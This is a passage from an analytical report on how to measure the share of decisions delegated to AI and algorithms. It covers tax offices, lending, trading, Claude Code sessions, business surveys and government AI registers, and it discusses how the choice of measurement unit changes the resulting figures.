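The south-western state of Baden-Württemberg publishes the number of cases as well as the rate. In the Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025), income tax cases rose from 4.12 million in 2022 to 4.69 million in 2024, and the rate (Autofallquote) rose from 12.61% to 15.93%. If the rate applies to all of these cases, the computer handled about 520,000 of them in 2022 and 747,000 in 2024. Its share rose by about a quarter, but the number of cases left for officials also grew, from about 3.60 million to 3.94 million. Across Germany, the number of full-time equivalent staff in tax offices fell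 by less than 1% over the same two years.

Calculating the tax due mostly means applying the statute to the declared figures, which a fixed program can do, as one did for Dutch student grants. But a person or a program also has to decide which returns an official should see. A program could do this with fixed thresholds, such as a limit on the size of deductions, or with a learned model that predicts which returns contain errors. The government didn't specify in its answer which method the tax offices use.

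The choice of unit matters here too. If software screens every return, it makes a decision about all of them, including the 83% that then go to officials. A return that it wrongly passes as harmless may never reach a person. The Autofallquote includes only assessments that the computer completes, so it leaves out the software's power over which returns officials examine. The AI that shortlisted projects for the town council had similar power over the council's agenda.

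### Consumer lending

A similar count for consumer loans in Europe has to start from lenders' own records, because lenders do not file each decision in a public database as platforms do with removals. Those records could support very different figures for the same bank. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. Its system approves 500 and refuses 200, and loan officers decide the other 300 with the help of a credit score, approving 120. The automatic loans average €2,000 and the officers' loans €20,000.

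| What the bank counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Applications that no officer decided | 70% |
| Loans granted without an officer | 81% |
| Money lent without an officer | 29% |
| Applications on which the score was decisive, if officers almost always follow it | 100% |

A bank might choose the second row to advertise its efficiency, or the third to reassure a regulator. Neither row includes refusals, the decisions applicants are most likely to contest. The last row follows the CJEU's approach in OQ's case.

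A lending decision can also combine both kinds of machine, as when a learned model produces the score and a fixed rule refuses everyone below 600 points. Classifying each decision only as "human" or "automated" would omit the role of the manager who chose the threshold.

### Trading on financial markets

Trading is the hardest of these cases to interpret because machines take part in most professional trades, but people decide what the trading is for and how much money it may risk.

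The EU defines algorithmic trading broadly. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a trade counts if a computer algorithm determines any parameter of the order, such as whether to place it, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. Software that only forwards orders to an exchange or alerts traders to opportunities doesn't count. Some firms argue that their trading isn't algorithmic because a trader has to authorise each order, but ESMA rejects this, since the computer has still determined part of the order.

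This rule counts a decision as made by a machine even when a person signs off on it, and even if the machine only chose the minute at which an order goes out. Under this definition, ESMA considers professional trading without algorithms an exception. The definition doesn't distinguish fixed instructions from strategies based on machine learning, so it can't be used to measure how much trading has moved from fixed instructions to machine learning.

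Algorithms made 57% of share trades on India's National Stock Exchange in April 2025, up from less than 50% a couple of years earlier, according to exchange data summarised by the broker Angel One in *Algo Trading Now Makes Up 57% of Equity Cash*. In futures and options, the proportion was about 70%. Angel One also summarised a study by the Indian market regulator, which found that algorithmic entities earned 99% of the gross derivatives profits of foreign portfolio investors and firms trading with their own money in the financial year to March 2026. The study classifies whole firms instead of single trades, so its figure may count some human decisions as algorithmic.

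Older data from Europe and the United States show that the machine share depends heavily on what is counted. In an ESMA study of 100 stocks in nine European countries, high-frequency trading accounted for about 60% of orders but 22% of the value traded, as WatersTechnology reported in *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*. CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a summary of ESMA's later report on data from May 2013, gives 24% to 43% of value, depending on the method. In American futures markets, the regulator CFTC (2019) found that the automated share rose from 45.8% to 59.5% for livestock and from 56.9% to 70.0% for base metals, compared with the previous two-year period. Automated orders there were smaller than manual ones, according to the National Law Review, so machines have a larger share of orders than of contracts traded.

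None of these shares measures how much the machine's choices affect the result. Suppose a pension fund decides to sell €10 million of stock today, and a broker's algorithm divides the sale into 5,000 orders. The machine's share of the decisions is 99.98%. Weighting decisions by the amount traded doesn't help, because the fund's one decision and the algorithm's 5,000 concern the same stock. If the price later moves by 10%, the decision to sell will have gained or cost the fund €1 million, while better or worse timing during the day might change the proceeds by 0.1%, or €10,000. If decisions are weighted by how much the fund could gain or lose from them, the machine's share is about 1%.

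The result would be different for a firm that lets an algorithm choose what to buy and sell. ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading include systems that generate orders from market signals, rebalance portfolios and adjust exposure to risk. If the firm sets only a list of shares to trade and a loss limit of €1 million a day, the algorithm makes most of the choices that profit depends on. A statistic on algorithmic orders would count this firm's trading and the pension fund's sale in the same way.

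In both cases, people still choose the mandate, set limits on losses and order sizes, and can stop the system. ESMA expects a firm that buys its algorithms from a supplier to be able to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. Firms must also test whether their systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

These powers work mostly in advance. When orders follow one another within fractions of a second, traders cannot examine each one, so software has to enforce the limits that people chose. After a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national regulators examined the automatic checks meant to stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange. Most firms had such checks, but they implemented and governed them in widely different ways, not always robustly. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material, untested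 change in an algorithm's behaviour. If that happened, people would lose some control even though the algorithmic share of trades stayed the same.

In professional trading, machines now make most decisions about the timing, price and size of individual orders, and at some firms they also choose what to trade. People still decide the purpose of the trading and the acceptable risk, though how much control this leaves them depends on how specific their instructions are.

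### Who decides in a coding session

The most direct attempt so far to measure who makes decisions when people work with an AI agent is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which also centers on the split between choosing a goal and carrying it out. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Code is an agent that reads and edits files, writes code and runs commands.

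Nobody logs decisions in such sessions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them from the transcripts. They instructed an AI classifier to list every meaningful decision and sort the list into *planning* decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and *execution* decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which programming language to use and which commands to run). The classifier then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. This gave the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions for each session.

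On average, Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions and 80% of the execution decisions, and users made the rest. An overall share would depend on how many decisions of each type the classifier happened to list. At these average shares, Claude would make 55% of all decisions in a session with equal numbers of both types, and 75% in a session with nine execution decisions for every planning decision. Reporting the two figures separately avoids this problem and keeps many small choices, such as file names, from outweighing the choice of what to build.

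Anthropic also measured delegation by counting what Claude did between messages. A typical session had about four turns. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, though some led to more than a hundred actions. If each prompt and action counted as one decision, Claude's share would be about 91%, much higher than its share of either type of decision in the first measure.

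The number of actions was also an ambiguous sign of who was in charge. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per turn, compared with eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. Longer chains of action thus went with less human control, but they also went with greater user expertise. Prompts from users whom Claude rated as novices at the task led to about five actions, and prompts from experts led to about twelve. The study's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but specifies exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices the case it gets wrong. A long chain of actions can mean either that the user left the planning to Claude or that she planned so well that Claude needed no further instructions.

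Sessions with more knowledgeable users also succeeded more often. The strictest measure of success required both a judgement that the user had achieved her goal and hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novice sessions met it 15% of the time, and sessions with users rated intermediate or above met it 28% to 33% of the time. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and the user's broad occupation, but people who differ in expertise may also differ in other ways. Still, the gap is some evidence that the planning done by users affects the results.

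The study also estimated what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace. These prices could be used as weights, so that decisions in an expensive project count for more than those in a quick repair. Anthropic calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly to compare tasks with one another. The average estimated value rose by 27% over the seven months. The mix of work also changed, as the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. If people delegate more in some kinds of work than in others, the average division of decisions could shift even if no one changed how they work.

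The measured share depends heavily on the classifier that labels the sessions. Anthropic checked some of its labels against automatic records and found, for example, that over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. Such records can confirm that a file changed, but not whose idea the change was. When a user types "yes" to a plan that Claude proposed, as when a reviewer approves a recommendation, the transcript may not show whether she considered an alternative. Anthropic's classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on most sessions, but the models could share the same bias. Anthropic also notes that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

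The sample also limits the result, because it covers only one product and Anthropic studied its own customers. People who write software can often test the output within minutes, which makes it easier to hand over execution and keep control of the goal than it would be in, say, a benefits office. The researchers also excluded non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person exchanging messages with it, although this is a substantial share of activity. Claude probably makes a larger share of the decisions in those runs than in the sessions Anthropic counted, because nobody is there to answer questions or change course.

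## What firms have delegated to AI

Outside coding, the evidence on what firms have delegated to AI comes largely from surveys in which someone at the company reports what AI does there. The surveys with the best samples ask mainly about AI use. Those that ask about delegation cover narrower groups, and their sponsors usually sell AI software or advice.

### Official figures on use

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks 200,000 businesses, from a panel of 1.2 million, whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share of businesses with employees that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

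The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on the survey's wording. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces how that wording changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about AI in any business function, so a furniture maker that uses AI only to screen job applicants could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 under the old wording, and about 30% did in February 2026 under the new wording. The share then took until October to rise another ten points, which suggests that the new wording caused most of the earlier jump.

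In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was previously called AI. The first two results under the new name, 24.2% and 25.0%, are close to the last one under the old name, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. By October 2026, the average adoption rate over six surveys was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for firms with five to nine. Adoption varies about as much by industry. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives rates of 39.7% for the information sector and 33.9% for finance and insurance in early May, compared with around 14% for retail.

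Because a few large firms employ many people, the share of workers whose employer uses AI is much higher than the share of firms that use it. Suppose nine shops have ten employees each and a supermarket chain has 910. If only the chain uses AI, 10% of the firms use it, but 91% of the workers have an employer that does. In the Census data for November 2025 to January 2026, weighting by employment raises the share using AI from 18% to 32%, according to the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

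Other surveys from the same months gave still higher figures, which the Federal Reserve (2026) compared.

| Survey, late 2025 | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers at firms that used AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who used generative AI for work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers at firms that used generative AI | 54% |
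| Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers at firms that used any AI | 78% |

Weighting by employment explains 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures. For the rest, according to TechInformed's summary, the Fed points to differences in the questions asked, in how much AI use respondents think is worth reporting, in what they know, and in their wish to give a respectable answer.

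Payment records avoid some of these problems, but their samples can still be unrepresentative. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, over twice the Census figure for use. The figure for use should be the higher one, since many firms use free tools. The payment data apparently come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may adopt software sooner than the average business.

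None of these figures distinguishes using AI from delegating to it. A bakery that had a chatbot draft its newsletter last week and a bank whose system refuses loans by itself both count as firms that use AI. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) describes a more detailed Bureau supplement that covers 15 business functions, such as finance and human resources. Even if we know that a firm uses AI in finance, we still don't know whether the software drafts invoices or pays them.

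The supplement does offer some indirect evidence. In their working paper on it, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report that 66% of firms use AI to augment workers' tasks and that 2% have reduced employment. These percentages must refer to firms that use AI, since only 18% did. But a firm can use AI to augment workers' tasks and still delegate a good deal to it. The benefits office whose reviewer studied one case in ten could truthfully report that AI was augmenting her work. Bonney and colleagues also found that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it, so the person who fills in the form may not know about some handovers.

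AI use can be far more common among businesses than full integration. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, and 86% used AI in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports from the same survey that 18% used AI agents, while 86% used standalone chatbots. Owners who sought out a business course are probably keener on new tools than other owners, and the 86% is about four times the share the Census Bureau finds among small firms.

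### Automated and collaborative use of Claude

AI suppliers can see what their customers ask for, so they don't have to rely on what customers report. Anthropic publishes data on the use of its Claude models in a series called the Economic Index. For the edition covering November 2025, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from its chat product and a million exchanges from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

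An AI classifier assigned most conversations to one of five patterns. Anthropic counts two as *automation*, in which the user hands Claude a task and either has minimal back-and-forth or gives feedback as needed. It counts the other three as *augmentation*, in which the user asks Claude for an explanation, works with it step by step, or asks it to check work the user has done.

In chat, 52% of conversations were augmentation and 45% were automation. Automation was more common in the API data, which mostly represent businesses, at about three-quarters of exchanges. This is to be expected, because companies can use an API to have a program send work to Claude, such as a thousand invoices overnight, without a person there to discuss it.

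Automation's share of chat use rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Anthropic thinks new product features may have encouraged people to collaborate more with the AI. It had also switched to a newer model to classify the chats, although it says such switches usually have modest effects.

Anthropic (2026) reports another slight move towards collaboration in chat in February 2026. For the API, it reports a slight rise in collaboration in the introduction but a sharp fall in automation in the main text. The API change is hard to interpret because a large share of the traffic by then came from Claude Code, a coding agent that splits a job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels separately. The automated share could therefore have fallen because the mix of requests changed, even if no company had taken work back from AI.

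The number of automated requests can grow even when the automated share really falls. Suppose businesses send 100 million requests in one month, 75% of them automated, and 200 million three months later, 65% of them automated. The share has fallen by ten percentage points, but the number of automated requests has grown from 75 million to 130 million.

A task can be highly automated in this sense and still leave the AI little to decide. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French. Anthropic found that chat users automated less than API users but gave Claude more autonomy on average. Their tasks were also longer, and would have taken a person working alone an estimated 3.1 hours on average, compared with 1.7 hours for API tasks. So businesses seem to hand over many fairly narrow tasks completely, such as sorting an email into one of several categories.

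Some of the growing uses are closer to consequential decisions. Two kinds of API workflow at least doubled their share of traffic between November and February: sales outreach, including research into which companies are promising customers, and trading and market operations, in which Claude might monitor a portfolio or propose specific investments. A trader can still make the decision, but proposing investments gives the AI some agenda control, as with the town council's shortlist.

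How much people delegate depends partly on the product. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) compares similar tasks across products. In chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A firm that moved its staff from chat to Claude Code might therefore delegate more without anyone deciding to.

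More experienced users, however, seem to delegate less. In the February data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, and more likely to work through them with Claude. Anthropic had earlier suspected that sophisticated users would automate more. The long-standing users are a selected group, because people who found Claude unhelpful had probably left. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that people simply delegate more as they get used to AI.

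The Economic Index covers only the use of Claude. It can't show how many decisions a company makes without Claude, or what the company does with Claude's output. For example, a bank might use Claude only to summarise documents, while a much older scoring system rejects loan applicants. The bank's Claude traffic would then reveal almost nothing about what controls its lending.

### How companies rearrange the work

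Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) is based on 66 interviews that the company's economists conducted at 58 firms that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often required the firm to reorganise roles and workplaces. The firms included start-ups, law practices, dental groups and a trucking company, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*.

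Interviewees at these firms described 100 internal tools in detail, 80 of which automated tasks that people used to do by hand. Only two firms said that AI had fully eliminated a role and led to someone losing their job, so redundancy figures would miss most of this delegation. About two-thirds of the firms had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and nine had cut outsourced work.

In other cases, AI took on work that nobody had been doing. One dental office uses an AI agent to answer late-night calls that used to go to voicemail. The agent may now decide which callers get an appointment, but it did not take that decision from a receptionist.

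Interviewees also gave reasons why firms stop short of full delegation. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that of nearly 300 uses of AI, 55% increased output or improved its quality and 19% had no clear benefit. In 5% of all cases, the time people spent checking the output cancelled out the time saved. The most frequent complaint, with 49 mentions, was the volume of material that people had to check. Expert review and testing came up 42 times, and regulation only four times. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic itself, where agents' interactive hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August.

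One firm hoped that AI would let it avoid 90% of the hires it had planned for processing incoming requests. Management thought employees would now need only two minutes to check each request, but they kept spending more than ten. They may have been protecting their jobs, since the magazine presents the case as an example of fear of layoffs, but they may also have been reading the files to check them properly. Either way, the longer checks kept some real authority with people.

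At another firm, management abandoned an agent it had already deployed because staff resisted it. Jedlička expects this kind of correction, which should become rarer if the gradual disempowerment argument is right. This is only one case, but the sample was unlikely to include many, because every firm was an Anthropic customer and a company that had given up on Claude altogether would not have been interviewed.

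Managers can press for delegation in several ways. In *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, Cawley (2026) reports that one was to move people's jobs towards tasks that AI can't yet do, and adds that workers can feel watched when leaders push AI. Five firms said they had pushed out employees who refused to use it. These accounts explain how a handover proceeds inside a firm better than any survey does. They can't show how common such handovers are, because Anthropic chose the firms for variety and relied mainly on what interviewees told it.

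### Agents with authority over money and contracts

EY (2026), the accounting and consulting group, asked more directly about authority. With the research firm Oxford Economics, it surveyed 1,754 leaders (1,606 senior executives and 148 senior government officials) from 25 countries in July and August 2026. Their organisations all used AI agents already and had annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million (at least $1 billion in larger markets). All respondents had at least moderate responsibility for AI.

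| What the organisation reports | Share |
|---|---|
| Uses agents for lower-risk internal tasks, such as finding or summarising documents | 83% |
| Uses agents for tasks that involve customers | 60% |
| Lets agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| Lets agents initiate financial transactions | 21% |
| Lets agents sign and execute contracts | 19% |
| Can halt an agent or revoke its access immediately | 65% |
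| Monitors most or all of its agents live | 52% |

The figures for transactions and contracts are the most informative because they describe particular acts. An agent that signs a contract commits the organisation to it. Initiating a payment can mean less, since many companies have one person prepare a payment and another release it, and an agent might have taken over only the preparation. The 41% is harder to interpret because respondents may differ in what they count as "material", which could be anything from a €5,000 refund to a factory closure.

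About a third of organisations said they would trust agents to act on financial transactions without prior human approval, but only 21% let agents initiate them. Asking only about trust would therefore have suggested more delegation than asking about practice.

Some of the 35% of organisations that do not report being able to halt an agent immediately may still let agents make material decisions. The percentages alone don't show how many. The overlap could be anywhere from zero to 35% of the sample, and EY would have to publish the answers to the two questions together to show the actual figure.

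Nearly all respondents to EY's survey (99%) had seen at least one problem or near miss with an agent in the past year. EY didn't measure severity, and it counted wrong actions that the organisation blocked before they had any effect, so the 99% would include a company whose checks stopped one misaddressed email.

EY's earlier results don't provide a trend either. In April 2025 it surveyed 500 business leaders, of whom 34% had begun to try agents and 14% had fully implemented them, according to Tech Brew's *Trust is the biggest obstacle to adopting AI agents, EY finds* (2025). The 14% and the 41% don't show growth over sixteen months, because EY limited the later survey to organisations that used agents and asked them about something else.

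Avanade, a technology consultancy, commissioned a survey in which the research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue about five kinds of AI. For each kind, more than half said that the systems their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports shares of 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for standalone tools that generate text or code, and 56% for each of the other three.

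This combines very different arrangements. A chatbot that tells customers the opening hours and a system that closes customers' accounts when it suspects fraud both act within defined rules without routine review. One of the five kinds, robotic process automation, is typically software that follows fixed steps, such as copying figures from one program into another. Firms had handed over this sort of work long before language models existed, and the software has about as much discretion as the Dutch student grants computer had.

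A survey by the software company SAS found an even higher figure. Nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries said that agents play some decision-making role in their organisations, according to Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026). "Some decision-making role" is a broad category that could include an agent preparing a table for a meeting.

### How 22% and "more than half" can both be true

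In the summer of 2026, about 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while more than half of Avanade's respondents said their AI could act without routine review. The second figure can be higher, even though firms must use AI to delegate to it, because the two surveys cover different populations.

In a hypothetical economy of 1,000 firms, 990 are small and ten are large. Of the small firms, 212 use AI, but none lets it act alone. Of the large firms, eight use AI and six let it act alone. A survey of all firms would find that 220, or 22%, use AI, while a survey of large firms would find that 60% let it act alone. Both results would be correct, but only 0.6% of all firms would have delegated anything to AI.

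The real gap between the two surveys has other causes too. In the Census data for October 2026, only about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, so looking only at firms of that size doesn't close the gap. A company with $500 million in revenue is usually much larger than one with 250 employees, and Avanade's sample was international. Its respondents also answered about systems their teams already use, so their answers don't cover companies that use none.

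The survey figures could be too high or too low because respondents may not know how their companies use AI. In the Avanade survey, 31% reported unapproved AI tools in their companies. Asked about uses their employer might not know of, a manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted uploading company information to an AI app. A head office that answers the Census Bureau may not know about such use. An executive who has approved letting agents handle refunds may overstate delegation, unaware that the refund team still checks every one. Avanade's respondents had the advantage of describing their own teams, but they still reported what they believed was running.

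People also have reasons to slant their answers. An executive may overstate how much the company has delegated to make it look advanced. A European lender has a legal reason to understate it, because calling a loan refusal a human decision may exempt the lender from the duties that apply to automated decisions, as SCHUFA tried to argue in OQ's case.

Sponsors affect surveys mostly through their choice of questions and headlines, and EY, Avanade and SAS all had a reason to ask questions that many people would answer with yes. EY sells consulting and assurance, and its press release leads with the finding that organisations with connected controls are more likely to report savings, which EY notes is a correlation. Avanade's chief executive used its survey to argue that most organisations are using AI to improve a business model that AI should replace. SAS benefits if executives believe that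 nearly all their competitors have given agents a role in decisions. These interests don't make the answers false, and EY in particular is open about its survey design.

The Census Bureau is the better guide to how many firms use AI, because it sells no AI and has by far the best sample. EY's questions, however, are closer to those needed to measure control. Until a statistical agency asks similar questions of a representative sample, EY's results are best read as evidence that some large organisations have given agents authority over money and contracts. They also give a rough indication of how common this is among organisations that already use agents.

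### From organisations to decisions

Even if EY's 41% were exactly right, it would not show what share of material decisions agents make. If 100 organisations each made 1,000 material decisions a year, and 41 of them let agents make some, agents could be making as few as 41 of the 100,000 decisions or nearly 41,000.

| Share delegated by each of the 41 organisations | Decisions made by agents, out of 100,000 | Agents' share |
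|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 0.4% |
| 10% | 4,100 | 4.1% |
| 50% | 20,500 | 20.5% |

The same survey result is compatible with agents making one decision in 250 or one in five. The range widens if organisations differ in size. If each of the 41 made 3,000 decisions a year and delegated half of them, while each of the others made 1,000, agents would make 34% of all decisions. EY surveyed only organisations that use agents, so the share across all large organisations would be lower. Adding another 100 organisations that make 1,000 decisions each and use no agents would reduce the 20.5% in the table to about 10%.

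A count of organisations is also a poor guide to change. It includes a company as soon as the company lets an agent make a material decision, and it stays the same if agents' share of those decisions later grows from 1% to 50%. The count could therefore rise quickly while agents handle a few trial cases, then level off over the years when they take over most of the work, which might make it look as if delegation had stopped.

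A survey could avoid much of this by asking about a specific kind of decision and a specific period. For example, it could ask how many supplier payments above €10,000 the company made last month, how many went out without a person deciding on each one, and what the payments were worth. Most finance departments could look up the total in their accounts. The number made without a human decision would be harder to obtain because people approve some payments without really considering them, so the survey would also have to ask how long approvers spent on a small sample of payments.

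## What governments and armed forces have delegated to AI

Several governments publish registers that name the AI systems their agencies use and describe each system's purpose. The registers are useful for finding where AI is used in government decisions, but most entries contain little information about whether an official or the system makes the decision.

### The US federal inventory

Every year US federal agencies send a list of their AI *use cases* to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. A use case is a purpose for which an agency uses AI, so one product can appear several times. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 use cases. Fewer than a third were in operation, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial rebuild of OMB's data file. It counts 1,040 deployed uses, 440 pilots, 1,479 uses still in development or procurement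 and 314 retired uses. The rest have no stage listed.

Even the inventory's growth rate is uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 41 agencies and a 69% increase over 2024, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 56 agencies and a 105% increase. GovExec starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, whereas the Brookings figures imply about 2,130.

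Some of the growth is only in reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokesperson told the trade publication FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to list research projects that it used to leave out. Without NASA, the increase in the Brookings figures would be about 50%.

Agencies must also identify their *high-impact* uses, which are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. They identified 445, or 12% of the total. OMB requires safeguards for these uses, such as testing, monitoring and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop the use.

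AI Analytics found that 16 of the 445 high-impact uses have an established appeal process. Agencies described the process as in progress for 78 and not applicable for 34, and left the field blank for 317. A blank doesn't mean that nobody can appeal, because OMB requires an answer only for fully deployed uses. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

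Some agencies have since supplied missing answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) completed the fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses around the deadline, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The consolidated file may not include these later answers, so the true number of uses with an appeal route could be well above 16.

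High-impact uses with human review cannot be counted, because the form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has no field for whether a person examines the AI's output before it takes effect. AI Analytics finds 37 uses with a fail-safe in place and labels the column "human failsafe", but the form's wording is only "appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm". A program that shuts down automatically when it malfunctions might qualify.

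### British, Canadian and Dutch registers

Other countries use different rules about who reports and what counts.

| Register | Entries | Who reports | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,611 uses in the 2025 edition | Federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies | National security systems and most basic and applied research; agencies report 20 common office uses only collectively |
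| United Kingdom | 125 records by April 2026 | Central government departments and public bodies that deal with the public | Tools with little influence on decisions about the public, and information exempt under freedom-of-information law |
| Canada | 409 systems at the launch in November 2025 | 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies | The register doesn't show whether the other bodies have no AI or have not reported it |
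| Netherlands | 675 algorithms in January 2025 | Central government bodies, which agreed to register high-risk AI by the end of 2025 | A separate category for algorithms with grounds for exemption |

The British register of algorithmic tools had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It had 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared. The government had promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record of every in-scope tool that departments had identified by that March, so the doubling mostly shows that departments worked through a list of existing tools. A missing record is weak evidence that a tool doesn't exist, because under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* a department can instead show how it plans to publish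 one.

Canada's register covers systems at every stage from early research to daily use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that 39% of the systems were in production and 86% were for internal use by government staff. The Dutch register covers algorithms in general, including ones that are not AI. The tax authority, for example, had no high-risk AI systems but 84 "impactful" algorithms, according to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Finance. In August 2025 the government was still considering whether to make registration compulsory (Dutch government, 2025).

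British and American rules can treat the same tool differently. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a department to publish a record if a tool has "significant influence" on a decision that affects the public, and sorting or scoring cases within a larger process can be enough. An American agency would list such a tool, but it could decide that the safeguards for high-impact uses don't apply because the score is not a principal basis for the final decision.

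Agencies determined that 110 uses "presumed high-impact" were not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had moved 32 out of the riskier category. They moved over half of these because the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who did the analysis, told FedScoop that she found the definition extremely narrow. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's rules, said that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision process at all.

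Her test would cover more systems, but some would be software with almost no effect on the outcome. The CJEU's test in OQ's case lies between the two, but an agency could apply it only if it had records of how often its staff depart from the software's recommendations.

### Why counting systems doesn't count decisions

Each register lists a system once, however much work it does. The VA's internal chatbot has more than 95,000 users, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026), but the chatbot could count as one entry, the same as a research prototype that three people have tried. If an agency replaced ten small programs with one that handled every benefit claim in the country, its number of entries would fall even though AI's role had grown.

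OMB's form has no field for how many cases a system handles, how many are passed to a person, or how many that person changes. The British template includes questions about how often a tool is used and what part people play, but departments answer in free text, which is hard to add up. Das and colleagues found that the Canadian register describes the technology much more fully than the discretion and training of the staff who work with it.

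Registers also miss systems that agencies have not reported. The FBI listed 50 AI uses in January 2026, but a few months later its chief AI officer said it had 139 approved uses, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The Small Business Administration has used machine learning since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool against fraud in pandemic loans, but it did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this delay, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*.

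### Benefits

The registers are more informative about what AI does within a particular function. In benefits administration, AI mostly seems to sort cases, gather evidence or flag claims for attention, while officials keep the right to decide.

Canada's employment department uses a model to find Employment Insurance cases in which recalculating a payment would change nothing. If officials skip those cases, the model's output determines the outcome, although the model never grants or refuses a benefit. A claimant whose payment should have changed would keep receiving the wrong amount because nobody would open her file. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs describes two algorithms at the Social Insurance Bank as *risk selection* tools, meaning they help choose which people to check.

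The VA has published more about results. Its Automated Decision Support system helped cut the average time to process a disability claim from 141 days to 81, according to FedTech. The department also reported that it got 94% of individual issues right but 83% of whole claims. These figures are consistent if a typical claim raises about three issues and the errors are independent, since 0.94³ is about 0.83. The whole-claim figure matters more to a veteran, because one wrong issue can change her payment.

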